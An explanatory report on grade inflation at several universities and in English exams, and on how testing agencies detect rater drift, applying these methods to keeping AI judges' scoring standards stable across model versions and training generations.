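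Developers, not the AI systems themselves, usually choose the judges. If a developer tries several judges and gives most of the labelling to the one that passes the most outputs, the next judge will learn mainly from lenient verdicts. This is an inference from the university case, and nobody knows how large the effect is in AI training.

Departments also compete for students. High enrolment secures teaching work for graduate students and can bring a department more faculty posts, so a department that grades strictly while others don't is at a disadvantage, even if every department would prefer stricter grading. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker called this a "race to the bottom" in remarks reported by Good Morning America. An AI judge doesn't depend on enrolment, so this incentive could affect a chain of judges only through the people who choose them.

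Other changes were deliberate but had unintended effects. Harvard encouraged teachers to consider students who were stressed or poorly prepared, and many teachers relaxed their requirements. Many also replaced high-stakes exams with frequent small assignments, which some later found better at rewarding effort than at measuring performance. Almost all the students in the 2025 survey described fair grades in terms of effort. Grading had become more lenient and had also come to give effort more weight. A developer who gives an AI judge new tasks or a new rubric could likewise change its standard without meaning to.

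As grades rise, they bunch at the top of the scale. When 24% of grades are A's, two grades picked at random are both A's about 6% of the time. When 60.2% are A's, this happens about 36% of the time, and in those cases the grades don't show which student did better. AI training loses information in the same way if a judge gives most outputs the top score, because equal rewards do not favour the better of two answers.

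Grade compression also changes students' behaviour. When most grades are A's, a single A− stands out, so students look for courses that seem to guarantee an A. A model whose developer assigns its tasks has no similar choice.

### Have grades risen because the work is better?

Some Princeton teachers say that students have earned their higher grades. In Cipriano (2026), *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*, the economist Smita Brunnermeier says grades have risen because students do better on exams and theses, helped by more resources than they had a decade ago. William Gleason, who teaches English, says that clear guidelines and feedback help more students do what teachers ask. A student leader argues that students arrive better prepared as admission becomes more selective.

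Some figures are consistent with these arguments. Harvard students reported spending 6.30 hours outside class on each course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. In England, the Office for Students estimated what share of graduates would have received a first-class degree in 2023–24 if universities had graded as they did in 2010–11. The estimate, which takes into account students' earlier results and subjects, was 17.7%, compared with the actual 28.8%. The regulator calls the difference "unexplained" because observable changes in the student population do not account for it. Possible causes include real improvement by students with similar backgrounds and changes in how universities assess students or calculate degree classes.

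To settle the question, researchers need a fixed measure of performance to compare with grades. Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022), in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, found one at a public liberal arts college in the United States. Two required science courses had final exams that staff graded by machine or in teams. In each course, nine of the twelve exams from 2001 to 2012 were identical to one from another year, so the researchers could compare students who got the same score on the same exam in different years.

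Later students received better course grades for the same score. Each later year of entry added 0.06 grade points, after adjusting for age, sex, race and admissions test results. Over the 11 years between the first and last groups, this adds up to about 0.66 points, roughly the difference between a B and an A−.

Denning and colleagues tested whether changes in student preparation and intake explained rising grades at nine large public universities. First-year GPA rose by 0.019 points per entry year between 1990 and 2000. Among students at the same university with the same admissions test scores, home area, major and first-semester courses, among other things, it still rose by 0.014 points per year. Measured differences between students and their courses therefore explained only about a quarter of the rise. In national surveys, students who left high school in 2004 had an average first-year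 GPA of 2.65, compared with 2.44 for those who left in 1992, although the later students had done slightly worse on mathematics tests before college.

The exam comparison has limits. The final exam counted for only 20% to 26% of the course grade, so students may have improved in other coursework. Across all first-year courses at the college, where exams could vary more, grades rose by only 0.021 points a year after adjustment for exam scores. If questions leaked from the repeated exams, that would probably make inflation look smaller, because later students with the same score would know less than earlier ones and should have done worse in the rest of the course.

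A recent drop in A's at Harvard suggests how far grading thresholds can move without any change in students. Cipriano reports that the share of A's fell from 60% to 53% in the autumn of 2025, after the college had urged teachers to curb inflation but before it had any cap. Students' work can hardly have worsened that much in one semester, so most of the drop probably came from stricter grading. The comparison is rough, though, because autumn courses may differ from those in the rest of the year.

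Better work may explain part of the rise in grades at some universities, and none of these studies measured the quality of work at Princeton. But the results from identical exams are hard to explain without lower standards. More lenient grading can also affect who gets a degree, because students with low grades risk dismissal. In the national data, rising first-year GPAs statistically accounted for 95% of an increase in college completion.

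### What happened when universities intervened

In 2004, Princeton recommended that each department give A-range grades for no more than 35% of coursework and 55% of independent work (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment and Grading*). The share of A grades had risen from 30% in 1974 to 48% in 2003, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Grading, Unbound*. It dropped to about 40% after the policy but stayed above 35%.

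Part of the drop came before the target took effect. *Grade Deflation at Princeton* reports that a Princeton committee reviewing the policy in 2014 attributed this early drop to the dean's conversations with departments and recommended more of them. The committee also found that people misread the targets as quotas and that students felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) announced that departments would set their own standards instead.

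The share of A-range grades then rose to two-thirds. Clarence Rowley, who chaired the committee, told Cipriano that it may have been "overly optimistic" to leave the problem to departments. Conversations may have lowered grades in 2004 partly because everyone knew a target was coming.

From autumn 2004, Wellesley's policy was that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, a B+. Most science departments already graded below this level, so Butcher and colleagues could use departments that did not need to change as a comparison. The table shows how the departments that had to lower their grades changed relative to the others.

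| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Average grade | −0.17 points |
| Share of A's | −14 percentage points, from about 29% |
| Share of B+, B and B− | +17 percentage points |
| Share of C− or below | No clear change |
| Enrolment in capped courses | −19% |
| Students majoring in the department | About −30% |
| Students who strongly recommended their teacher | −5 percentage points, from 61% |

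Wellesley's cap on average grades reduced grade compression, but the departments that complied lost students. Black students' grades fell by 0.36 points, about twice the average drop. Butcher and colleagues suggest that compression had hidden existing gaps, though they note that greater pressure over grades could also have widened them. From 2006, averages in the affected departments rose gradually to slightly above the cap. Wellesley abolished the cap in 2019 and now requires departments to discuss their grading every year.

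Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to cap the number of A's, as Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports. From autumn 2027, a teacher may give A's to 20% of a course's students plus four more. This allows six A's in a seminar of ten and 34 in a lecture course of 150. Because the cap covers all courses with letter grades, a strict teacher should lose fewer students to lenient colleagues. But the cap doesn't limit A− grades, so grades could cluster there instead.

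### How England brought exam grades back down

England's school exams use a method called comparable outcomes, which accounts for differences between year groups. For A-levels, usually taken at 18, exam boards predict what share of the year group would get each grade if pupils did as well as earlier pupils with similar results in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The boards use this prediction and examiners' judgment of pupils' work to set the mark needed for each grade. If a paper is unusually hard, the required marks go down.

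In 2020 and 2021 the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and grades came mainly from teachers' assessments. The share of A-level grades at A or A* in England rose from about 25% in 2019 to 44% in 2021. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then planned a return to the 2019 standard in two steps. In 2022 exam boards aimed for a midpoint between 2019 and 2021, and the share fell to about 36%. In 2023 they returned close to the 2019 standard, and the share fell to between 26% and 27%.

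A regulator that oversees a few exam boards can coordinate such a change far more easily than thousands of university teachers can. The correction also disadvantaged pupils who sat exams in 2023, because they needed better work for an A than pupils who received grades in 2021.

The comparable outcomes method assumes that pupils with the same earlier results will do equally well later. If schools start to teach 16- to 18-year-olds better, the predicted grades will be too low. Unless exam boards have other evidence of the improvement, they will raise the marks required for each grade and hide it.

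### A fixed share of A's is not a fixed standard

A cap on A's can hide real improvement, as an invented example using Harvard's formula shows. In a course of 100 students, the formula allows up to 24 A's. Exam scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 14, and a score of 80 shows work worth an A. In the first year, 24 students reach 80. On a later, equally difficult exam, everyone scores either 7 points higher or 7 points lower. The teacher gives the full 24 A's in every case.

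| Year group | Students who score at least 80 | A's awarded | Score needed for an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 80 |
| Better | 42 | 24 | 87 |
| Worse | 11 | 24 | 73 |

In the better group, 18 students who would have received an A in the first year do not get one. In the worse group, 13 students get an A for work that would not have earned one in the first year. The share of A's is 24% every time, so the grades don't show changes in the work or the threshold. Detecting these changes requires comparing work from different years directly, which testing agencies do by equating scores and rescoring old scripts.

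The same problem would arise if a developer tried to control an AI judge's leniency by making it pass a fixed share of each batch. A better model would pass no more often than a worse one, and the judge's threshold would move whenever the model changed. If the next judge were then trained on these verdicts, it would learn a different threshold from each batch.

A cap makes more sense if grades are meant to compare students. Harvard's handbook reserves an A for "extraordinary distinction" but describes grades of A− and above as reflecting "full mastery". Everyone in a class can master the material, but distinction depends on how others perform. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), by the editors of Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, objects that the policy confuses a common standard with a common distribution of grades. It points to advanced mathematics and physics courses,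 whose students distinguished themselves before they enrolled.

The cap may also change what teachers value. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that some performance courses are replacing "vibes-based" grading with more concrete measures, while others are considering dropping letter grades. Concrete measures may make grading more consistent, but they could favor things that are easy to count, such as wrong notes, over musical expression.

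## How do testing agencies detect rater drift and keep scores comparable?

Testing agencies employ people to score essays and other written answers, and the group of raters changes from year to year. When average scores rise, agencies need to know whether students are writing better or raters have become more lenient. They cannot learn this from a cap on grades.

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know. For the 2022 reading tests, 231 raters scored about 1.5 million written answers, or roughly 6,500 each. Rater drift is a change over time in how severely or consistently raters apply the same scoring guide. It can occur over just a few days of scoring or between one test year and the next.

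### Checks during scoring

Agencies try to prevent drift by training raters. According to NCES, specialists use 200 sample answers to each new NAEP question to choose benchmark papers, which illustrate each score, and to assemble practice and qualifying sets. Before scoring longer answers, raters must score a qualifying set for which the trainers already know the correct scores. When a question returns in a later year, trainers go back to the archived material, according to NCES's *Training for Scoring of NAEP Items*. Raters learn one question, score every answer to it, and only then train for the next.

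Raters may still drift after training, so agencies also include benchmark papers in live scoring. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, did this for an Advanced Placement exam, which American students take for college credit. Each essay normally got a single rating, which gave no way to compare raters on the same work. The researchers had experienced raters agree on scores for benchmark essays, then gave copies to the other raters during scoring. If a rater's scores for these essays rise over the week relative to the agreed scores, the rater has become more lenient. The method works best when raters can't tell which papers are benchmarks, because they might take more care with those.

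Double scoring compares raters with each other. In large NAEP assessments, a second rater scores about 5% of the answers to each question, and in small ones about 25%. Supervisors also review about 5% of each rater's scores. These checks find raters whose scoring differs from their colleagues'. But if every rater becomes more lenient by the same amount, they still agree with each other as much as before, so double scoring doesn't detect the change.

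### Trend scoring

To detect a shift that all raters share, agencies use trend scoring, in which current raters rescore papers from an earlier year. The figures in this invented example are average scores.

| Papers | Year-one raters | Year-two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 3.20 | 3.45 |
| Year two | – | 3.60 |

Scores appear to have risen by 3.60 − 3.20 = 0.40. Of that rise, 3.45 − 3.20 = 0.25 is drift, because it is the difference between two averages for the same year-one papers. The remaining 3.60 − 3.45 = 0.15 is improvement, since the year-two raters scored both sets of papers.

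The calculation assumes that the rescored papers represent all year-one papers, and that raters treat old and new papers alike. The second assumption could fail if raters recognise old papers, for example from references to past events.

To decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, NCES's *t statistics* gives the formula

t = D / (s / √N),

where D is the average change in score, s is the standard deviation of the changes and N is the number of rescored papers. With 500 papers and a standard deviation of 0.7, a drift of 0.25 gives a t of 8.0. Under the rule that NCES described in 2009, raters had to stop if t fell outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, and could resume only after the trainer and supervisor had decided how to fix the problem. NCES estimated that this strict limit would stop scoring without good reason in about 15% of checks with large samples.

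NAEP also monitors how often old and new scores match exactly. NCES allows this match rate to differ from the agreement between raters in the previous assessment by up to 8% for questions with two or three possible scores, and by up to 10% for those with four to six. The sign of the t statistic shows whether raters have become more lenient or stricter, which the match rate does not.

With the same 500 papers, a shift of up to about 0.05 would pass the t check. If an agency compared each year only with the one before, such shifts could add up, as in the illustration of ten small steps. NAEP's archived training papers help prevent this by tying new raters to the original scoring of a question, not just to the latest raters' interpretation.

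### When the spread of scores changes

Subtracting 0.25 from every year-two score would be correct only if raters had become equally lenient towards all papers. Suppose instead that the year-one papers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 when year-one raters scored them, but only 0.60 when year-two raters did. The year-two raters make more use of the middle of the scale. To convert one of their scores, y, into a year-one score, x, an agency can match both the averages and the spreads:

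x = 3.20 + (0.80 / 0.60) × (y − 3.45).

| Year-two raters' score | Equivalent year-one score | Drift at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.60 | +0.65 |
| 3.45 | 3.20 | +0.25 |
| 3.60 | 3.40 | +0.20 |
| 4.65 | 4.80 | −0.15 |

The year-two average of 3.60 now converts to 3.40, so the apparent gain of 0.40 is 0.20 drift and 0.20 improvement. Raters have become much more lenient towards weak papers and slightly stricter towards the best ones. A correction based only on the averages would leave weak writers' scores too high.

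The formula can't help if scores bunch together because raters have become worse at telling papers apart, as may have happened with the AI reviewers trained on AI reviews.

### Choosing which old papers to rescore

The choice of papers to rescore can make it look as if raters' standards have drifted when they haven't. Suppose that raters can give only a 1 or a 2, that 90% of papers deserve a 2, and that raters in both years apply the same standard and are right 90% of the time. Of every 100 papers, 18 receive a 1, but nine of these deserved a 2. When new raters rescore the papers that got a 1, they give half of them a 2. When they rescore the papers that got a 2, they give 89% of them another 2.

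If an agency rescores a representative sample, upward and downward errors cancel out and the average stays at 1.82. If it rescores equal numbers of 1s and 2s, the average rises from 1.50 to about 1.70, so the new raters look more lenient when they are not.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) studied rater drift at ETS, a large American testing organisation, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. In one of their examples, the standard test shows no drift, more leniency or more strictness, depending only on which papers the agency selected to rescore. Oversampling rare scores gives agencies enough examples to see what raters are getting wrong. NAEP uses a mixture of equal and representative sampling.

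The solution is to compare the new scores with second scores from the original year. In the example, a second rater in year one would also have given a 2 to half of the papers that first got a 1, so the comparison correctly shows no drift. Donoghue and Sgammato tested this approach in a simulation with 78,750 combinations of conditions. The approach falsely detected drift about 2% of the time on average, regardless of how they selected the papers.

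They note that the same issue arises when an agency compares a scoring program with its revised version. It could also mislead developers who check a new AI judge on equal numbers of outputs that the old judge passed and failed. If the old verdicts contain errors and most outputs pass, the new judge will seem lenient even if it applies the same standard.

### Estimating each rater's severity

Averages don't show which raters have changed, and a rater with a high average may simply have received better papers. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, separates these influences. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), it is

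ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − λⱼ − τₖ.

- P(k) is the probability that rater j gives student n a score of k on question i, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next lower score.
- θₙ is the student's ability.
- δᵢ is the question's difficulty.
- λⱼ is the rater's severity.
- τₖ is the difficulty of moving up from a score of k − 1 to k.

Suppose a student's ability is 1 and the question's difficulty, the step and the rater's severity are all 0. The right-hand side is then 1, so the higher of the two scores is e¹, or 2.7, times as likely as the lower one. This means that a rater choosing between the two scores gives the higher one 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 0.5 gives it 62% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, except that the student's answer is compared with the rater's threshold instead of with another answer.

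To allow for drift, researchers replace λⱼ with λⱼₜ, the severity of rater j at time t. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, adds the assumption that severity usually changes gradually:

λⱼₜ ~ Normal(λⱼ,ₜ₋₁, σⱼ).

A rater's severity each day follows a bell curve centred on the previous day's severity. The standard deviation σⱼ is small for a steady rater and large for one who drifts. Each day's estimate also draws on the days around it, which helps when there are few scores per rater.

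Uto had ten raters score 134 student essays over four days. Six showed little or no drift. One became more lenient, with severity falling from 0.44 to −0.02 over three days on a scale where students' ability has a standard deviation of 1. To test the model, Uto told another rater to become stricter each day, and the estimate of that rater's severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32.

The model can't detect every kind of drift. Only the difference between ability and severity affects the scores, so lowering every rater's severity by 0.25 has the same effect as raising every student's ability by 0.25. If all the raters and papers are new, the model can't separate leniency from improvement. Separating them requires papers that both years' raters have scored, as in trend scoring, or other evidence that links the years.

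The many-facet Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls unrealistic in many settings. Newer versions relax this assumption and allow a rater's score for one response to depend on earlier ones. These versions estimate more quantities, so they generally need more data.

### Equating through common questions

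Agencies replace many questions each year so that students can't learn the answers in advance, and the new questions may be harder or easier. Equating uses questions that appear in both years to adjust for any difference in difficulty.

Suppose year-one students get 60% right on both the common questions and the rest of the test. Year-two students get 62% right on the common questions and 57% on the new ones. The agency infers from the common questions that year-two students are 2 points better. If the new questions were as hard as the ones they replaced, year-two students should have got 62% on them. They got 57%, so the new questions are 5 points harder, and the agency adjusts the scores to compensate.

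This requires the common questions to be as difficult as before for students of the same ability. They must also cover roughly the same mix of skills as the whole test, and raters must score them by the same standard.

One question that violates these conditions can distort the result. Suppose one of ten common questions leaks. Correct answers rise by 2 points on the other nine and by 32 on the leaked one, so the average rise is (9 × 2 + 32) / 10 = 5 points. The agency reports an improvement of 5 points instead of 2, and concludes that the new questions are 8 points harder instead of 5.

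Rater drift has the same effect when common questions include essays, because equating treats rater leniency as student ability. *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, by Liao and colleagues, found large errors when an agency used common essays without having current raters rescore the old ones. Linking with only multiple-choice questions reduced the error for most students, but it was still more than half a point. Rescoring with one rater worked about as well as with two. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, by Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, examined how rater severity affected statewide reading and writing scores, and warned that it can make essays unsuitable as common questions.

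An agency can look for common questions whose difficulty has changed much more than the others', but deciding what to do with them is harder. Sukin (2010) points out in *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn* that the cause is not always clear, and that removing a question can leave the rest unrepresentative of the test. A question on a topic that schools have started to teach better would also stand out, and dropping it would remove real improvement from the comparison. If every common question has leaked a little, none will stand out.

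According to NCES, NAEP sometimes treats such a question as a different question in each year. The question still counts towards students' results but no longer links the scores from different years. When too much has changed, the agency may stop comparing new results with old ones. When NAEP's writing test moved to computers in 2011, NCES started a new scale that it does not link to earlier results.

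### How large is the drift?

In large, closely monitored programmes, rater drift can have a very small overall effect. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), from the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, covers a test that several American states used from 2016 to 2018. It compares raters' scores on benchmark answers with experts' scores on the same answers. Raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter in some respects and moderately more lenient in others. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable.

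The cumulative effect of rater drift on students' final scores was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. Changes in parts of the test may have been larger, since strictness in one part offsets leniency in another. The result covers only three years of a programme with regular checks, so it doesn't show how far unmonitored raters would drift.

*Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes an earlier study in which trained raters' severity differed on each of seven scoring days. In Park's own simulations, changes in severity hardly affected whether responses were placed in the correct category, while changes in raters' ability to tell responses apart mattered more. But Park used statistical models that estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it, so an agency that reports raw scores would not have the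 same protection against changes in severity.

Studies disagree about how stable raters are over many years. *Marking consistency over time* cites a ten-year study in which most judges kept their own level of leniency even after retraining. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual severity and consistency were not stable. An agency therefore can't safely measure a rater's severity once and apply the same correction for years.

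Raters' accuracy and use of the score scale can change as well as their severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from an Advanced Placement English exam and found that some raters' accuracy changed as scoring went on, while others started to use particular score categories differently. A rater who begins to avoid both the highest and lowest scores may keep the same average, so a check on averages would not detect the change.

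The causes of drift are less well understood than the statistics. One cause is contrast with the previous paper. *Marking consistency over time* cites a 1997 study in which markers judged weak work more harshly after good work, and good work more favourably after weak work. This resembles the carry-over between trials that may help explain why people's thresholds shift when flaws become rare. Park also lists general impressions that influence scores for specific qualities, differences in raters' past experience, and reluctance to use the ends of the scale.

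### AI graders as raters

Agencies have for some time considered using computers to hold a scale steady. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, evaluated ETS's essay-scoring program, e-rater, for this purpose on the GRE, a graduate admissions test. A program doesn't drift if nobody updates it, but vendors update the commercial language models that some AI judges are built on, often for reasons unrelated to grading.

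*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the methods of rater research to 12 language models, each of which scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model's scores were 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest model's were 189 points below. Yet all 12 models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would not know how strict it was.

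On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of the strictest and most lenient AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with just two people exaggerates the contrast, but on a fairer measure the AI judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

Sunkavalli also compared successive versions on the Brazilian essays.

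| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next. The essays were the same, so a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' average score fall by 133 points even though their writing had not changed. Newer models have replaced these, but the size of the shifts suggests that developers should check every update.

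The changes fit the definition of standard drift if nobody intended them. The study doesn't show that any model learned from its predecessor's scores. It also doesn't show whether the models themselves caused the changes, because the company hosting them may also have changed the software that runs them.

Rescoring 20 fixed essays with both versions would have caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100 essays. More essays help because the standard error of the average change shrinks with the square root of the number of essays, the same √N as in NAEP's t statistic. Even for the pair of versions whose scores differed most consistently, the change had a standard deviation of 47 points across essays, which gives a standard error of about 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100.

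Correcting the scores only partly worked. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each judge's average offset, then subtracted it. This removed almost all of the false 133-point decline, but the judges' typical error on individual essays fell only from 191 points to 160. Adjusting for the spread of scores as well brought the error to 154, a further drop too small to be conclusive. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

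Correcting for a judge's average severity or scoring essays repeatedly doesn't fix disagreements about which essays are better. Corrections also didn't transfer reliably to other tasks, because a judge's severity changed with the rubric and the set of essays. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from practice websites, so part of the remaining error may be in those human scores.

Researchers can use the many-facet model for AI judges too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to ratings of hateful comments, and treats poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured, rather than a reason to adjust the model. If a new judge's ratings no longer fit the model, the judge may be rating a different quality, which a correction for severity would not reveal.

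### What carries over to AI evaluators

Trend scoring is more powerful when the old evaluator is still available. An agency can't ask its year-one raters to score year-two papers as they would have in year one, because the raters have changed too. But a developer who has kept the old model can run it on the new outputs, which fills the empty cell in the trend-scoring table, here with an invented value of 3.50.

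| Outputs | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.20 | 3.45 |
| New | 3.50 | 3.60 |

The new evaluator is more lenient by 0.25 on old outputs but by only 0.10 on new ones. It may have relaxed its standard mainly for faults that have since become rare. Or the old evaluator may overrate the new outputs because it misses their subtler mistakes, as the ageing judges of mathematics solutions did. The developer can find out which by looking at the outputs on which the two evaluators disagree most.

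AI evaluators are also cheap enough to run that a developer can rescore every old output instead of a sample. This avoids the false drift that an unrepresentative sample can cause.

However, the old evaluator has to remain available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it had finished the English ones. Developers can keep a copy of an open model, but they depend on the provider for access to a hosted one. If they expect to lose access, they should first have the model score a varied set of outputs.

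A leaked set of scored outputs can make an evaluator look more stable than it is, whereas a leaked exam question makes students look better than they are. Suppose a new evaluator memorised the old outputs and their scores during training. It gives the old outputs an average of 3.20 again, although it is 0.25 more lenient than its predecessor towards everything else. The developer would then mistake the whole 0.40 rise for improvement.

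Sunkavalli checked whether the essays had leaked into the models' training data by giving each model the first 150 words of an essay and seeing whether it could continue word for word. None did so more often than chance would predict, but the test is weak because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Exam agencies keep questions in current use secret. Developers can keep their reference outputs secret too, although scoring them with a hosted model means sending them to another company.

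Replacing many raters with one evaluator also removes a safeguard. If 100 raters' severities change independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25, their average typically changes by only 0.025. When a single evaluator shifts by 0.25, every score shifts with it. However, a developer has only one evaluator to correct, while an agency has to retrain many raters. The developer can also go back to the previous version if it is still available.

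## Can fixed human references hold a standard in place?

Trend scoring works because the old papers and their scores stay the same while the raters change. Developers of AI evaluators can build such a reference in four ways, which differ in what stays fixed.

| Reference | What stays fixed | How developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen human-scored items | A set of outputs and their human scores | Test every new evaluator on them |
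| Frozen earlier evaluator | An old model and its instructions | Run it beside the new evaluator on current outputs |
| Original human data in every training round | The first round's human labels | Train each new evaluator on them, together with newer synthetic judgments |
| Fresh human judgments each cycle | The use of people as judges, and their guidelines | Have people score a sample of current outputs, for testing or training |

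A frozen evaluator is only an indirect human reference, because it repeats its own mistakes as well as what it learned from people. Frozen items cannot hold a standard in place by themselves either, because they only show that a new evaluator's standard has moved. The developer then has to retrain the evaluator, reject it or stop its training early, as Liu and colleagues did. Fresh judgments are the only human reference that covers new kinds of output, but the raters' threshold may have moved since the last cycle.

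### How far does a reference pull a standard back?

A simple model with invented numbers gives a rough answer. Let Dₙ be the distance between the nth generation's threshold and the original human one, in standard deviations of output quality. Each round of training adds a bias b, always towards leniency. A fraction a of the training labels comes from people who still apply the original standard, and the rest come from the previous evaluator. The labels therefore carry over only 1 − a of the earlier drift:

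Dₙ = (1 − a)Dₙ₋₁ + b.

Training adds a bias b in each generation, so without human labels, drift after ten generations is 10b. Human labels remove a fraction a of the current drift D in each generation. Drift stops growing when the amount removed, aD, equals b, so it settles at b/a. The table uses b = 0.05.

| Generation | No human labels | a = 0.05 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
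| 5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Long run | No limit | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

When a fifth of the labels are human, drift settles at 0.25. Without human labels, it reaches 0.50 after ten generations and keeps growing. Human labels therefore limit drift but do not remove it. If the original threshold passed half of all outputs, evaluators pass 60% once drift settles. A developer who sees the pass rate level off may conclude that the standard is safe, even though it is now more lenient than the original.

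A developer can also create the pull by measuring drift on frozen items and correcting part of it in each round. Then *a* is the share of the drift that the correction removes.

The result depends on the bias always having the same direction. If each round instead shifted the threshold by about 0.05 in a random direction, the typical distance after ten generations would be 0.16 without human labels and 0.08 if a fifth of the labels were human.

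### Keeping the original data

Most of the evidence on keeping human data in recursive training comes from models that produce text or images. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. They either replaced the previous training set with each model's output or added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories. With replacement, the models' error on unseen stories rose over the generations at every model size, but with accumulation it stayed level or fell.

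The dataset's larger size alone does not explain the difference. When the researchers enlarged a purely synthetic dataset to the same size, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

A mathematical version of the experiment shows why the old data help. Each generation fits a linear model to its data, then produces a new batch with random noise. If E is the first generation's error, the error after n generations is

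replacing data: n × E

accumulating data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E.

When data accumulate across generations, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise moves the fit by 1/n as much as it would alone and adds 1/n² as much squared error. If E is the squared error that one generation's noise would cause alone, the total never exceeds π²/6 times E, or about 1.64E. After ten generations, the squared error is 1.55E if the data accumulate and 10E if each batch replaces the last.

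Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The language experiment used no human data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories. It therefore shows the value of keeping the first dataset, even when humans didn't write it.

Developers who collect data from the web usually cannot tell which of it came from humans. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, modelled this situation with a bell curve. Each generation estimates the curve's average and spread from a growing pool of unlabelled real and synthetic data. They proved that the estimates eventually reach the true values if every new batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly.

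The estimate of the average improves at the best possible rate while less than half of each batch is synthetic. With a larger synthetic share it improves more slowly, and with very little real data it needs an impractical number of rounds to become accurate.

### Does this carry over from text to judgments?

These two proofs cover random error, which has no preferred direction. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the estimated average is unbiased in every generation, so fresh data only have to reduce the noise. A judge that leans towards leniency errs in one direction, which the proofs don't cover. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies generators of the kind used for images, which also receive a fixed share of fresh data in every round. It shows that one kind of error, which it calls truncation, is enough on its own to move them progressively further from the real data.

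The simple model shows what happens if a developer keeps the original human labels and accumulates synthetic ones, but adds no new human labels. If every batch is the same size, drift in generation n is

b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

With a bias of 0.05, the total drift is 0.15 after ten generations and 0.26 after a hundred. Unlike the sum for random noise, it has no upper limit, because the human labels become an ever smaller part of the data. Keeping the original labels greatly slows the drift from a steady bias, but the developer can stop its growth only by keeping the human share constant, either by adding new human labels or by giving the old ones more weight.

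Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a similar result for labels. In their setting, people add m labels in each round and the current model adds k. If a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, the total bias that the loop adds is at most

((m + k) / m) × δ.

With 200 human labels, 800 model labels and a δ of 0.05, the limit is 0.25. The formula is again b/a, where b is the bias δ and a is the human share m / (m + k).

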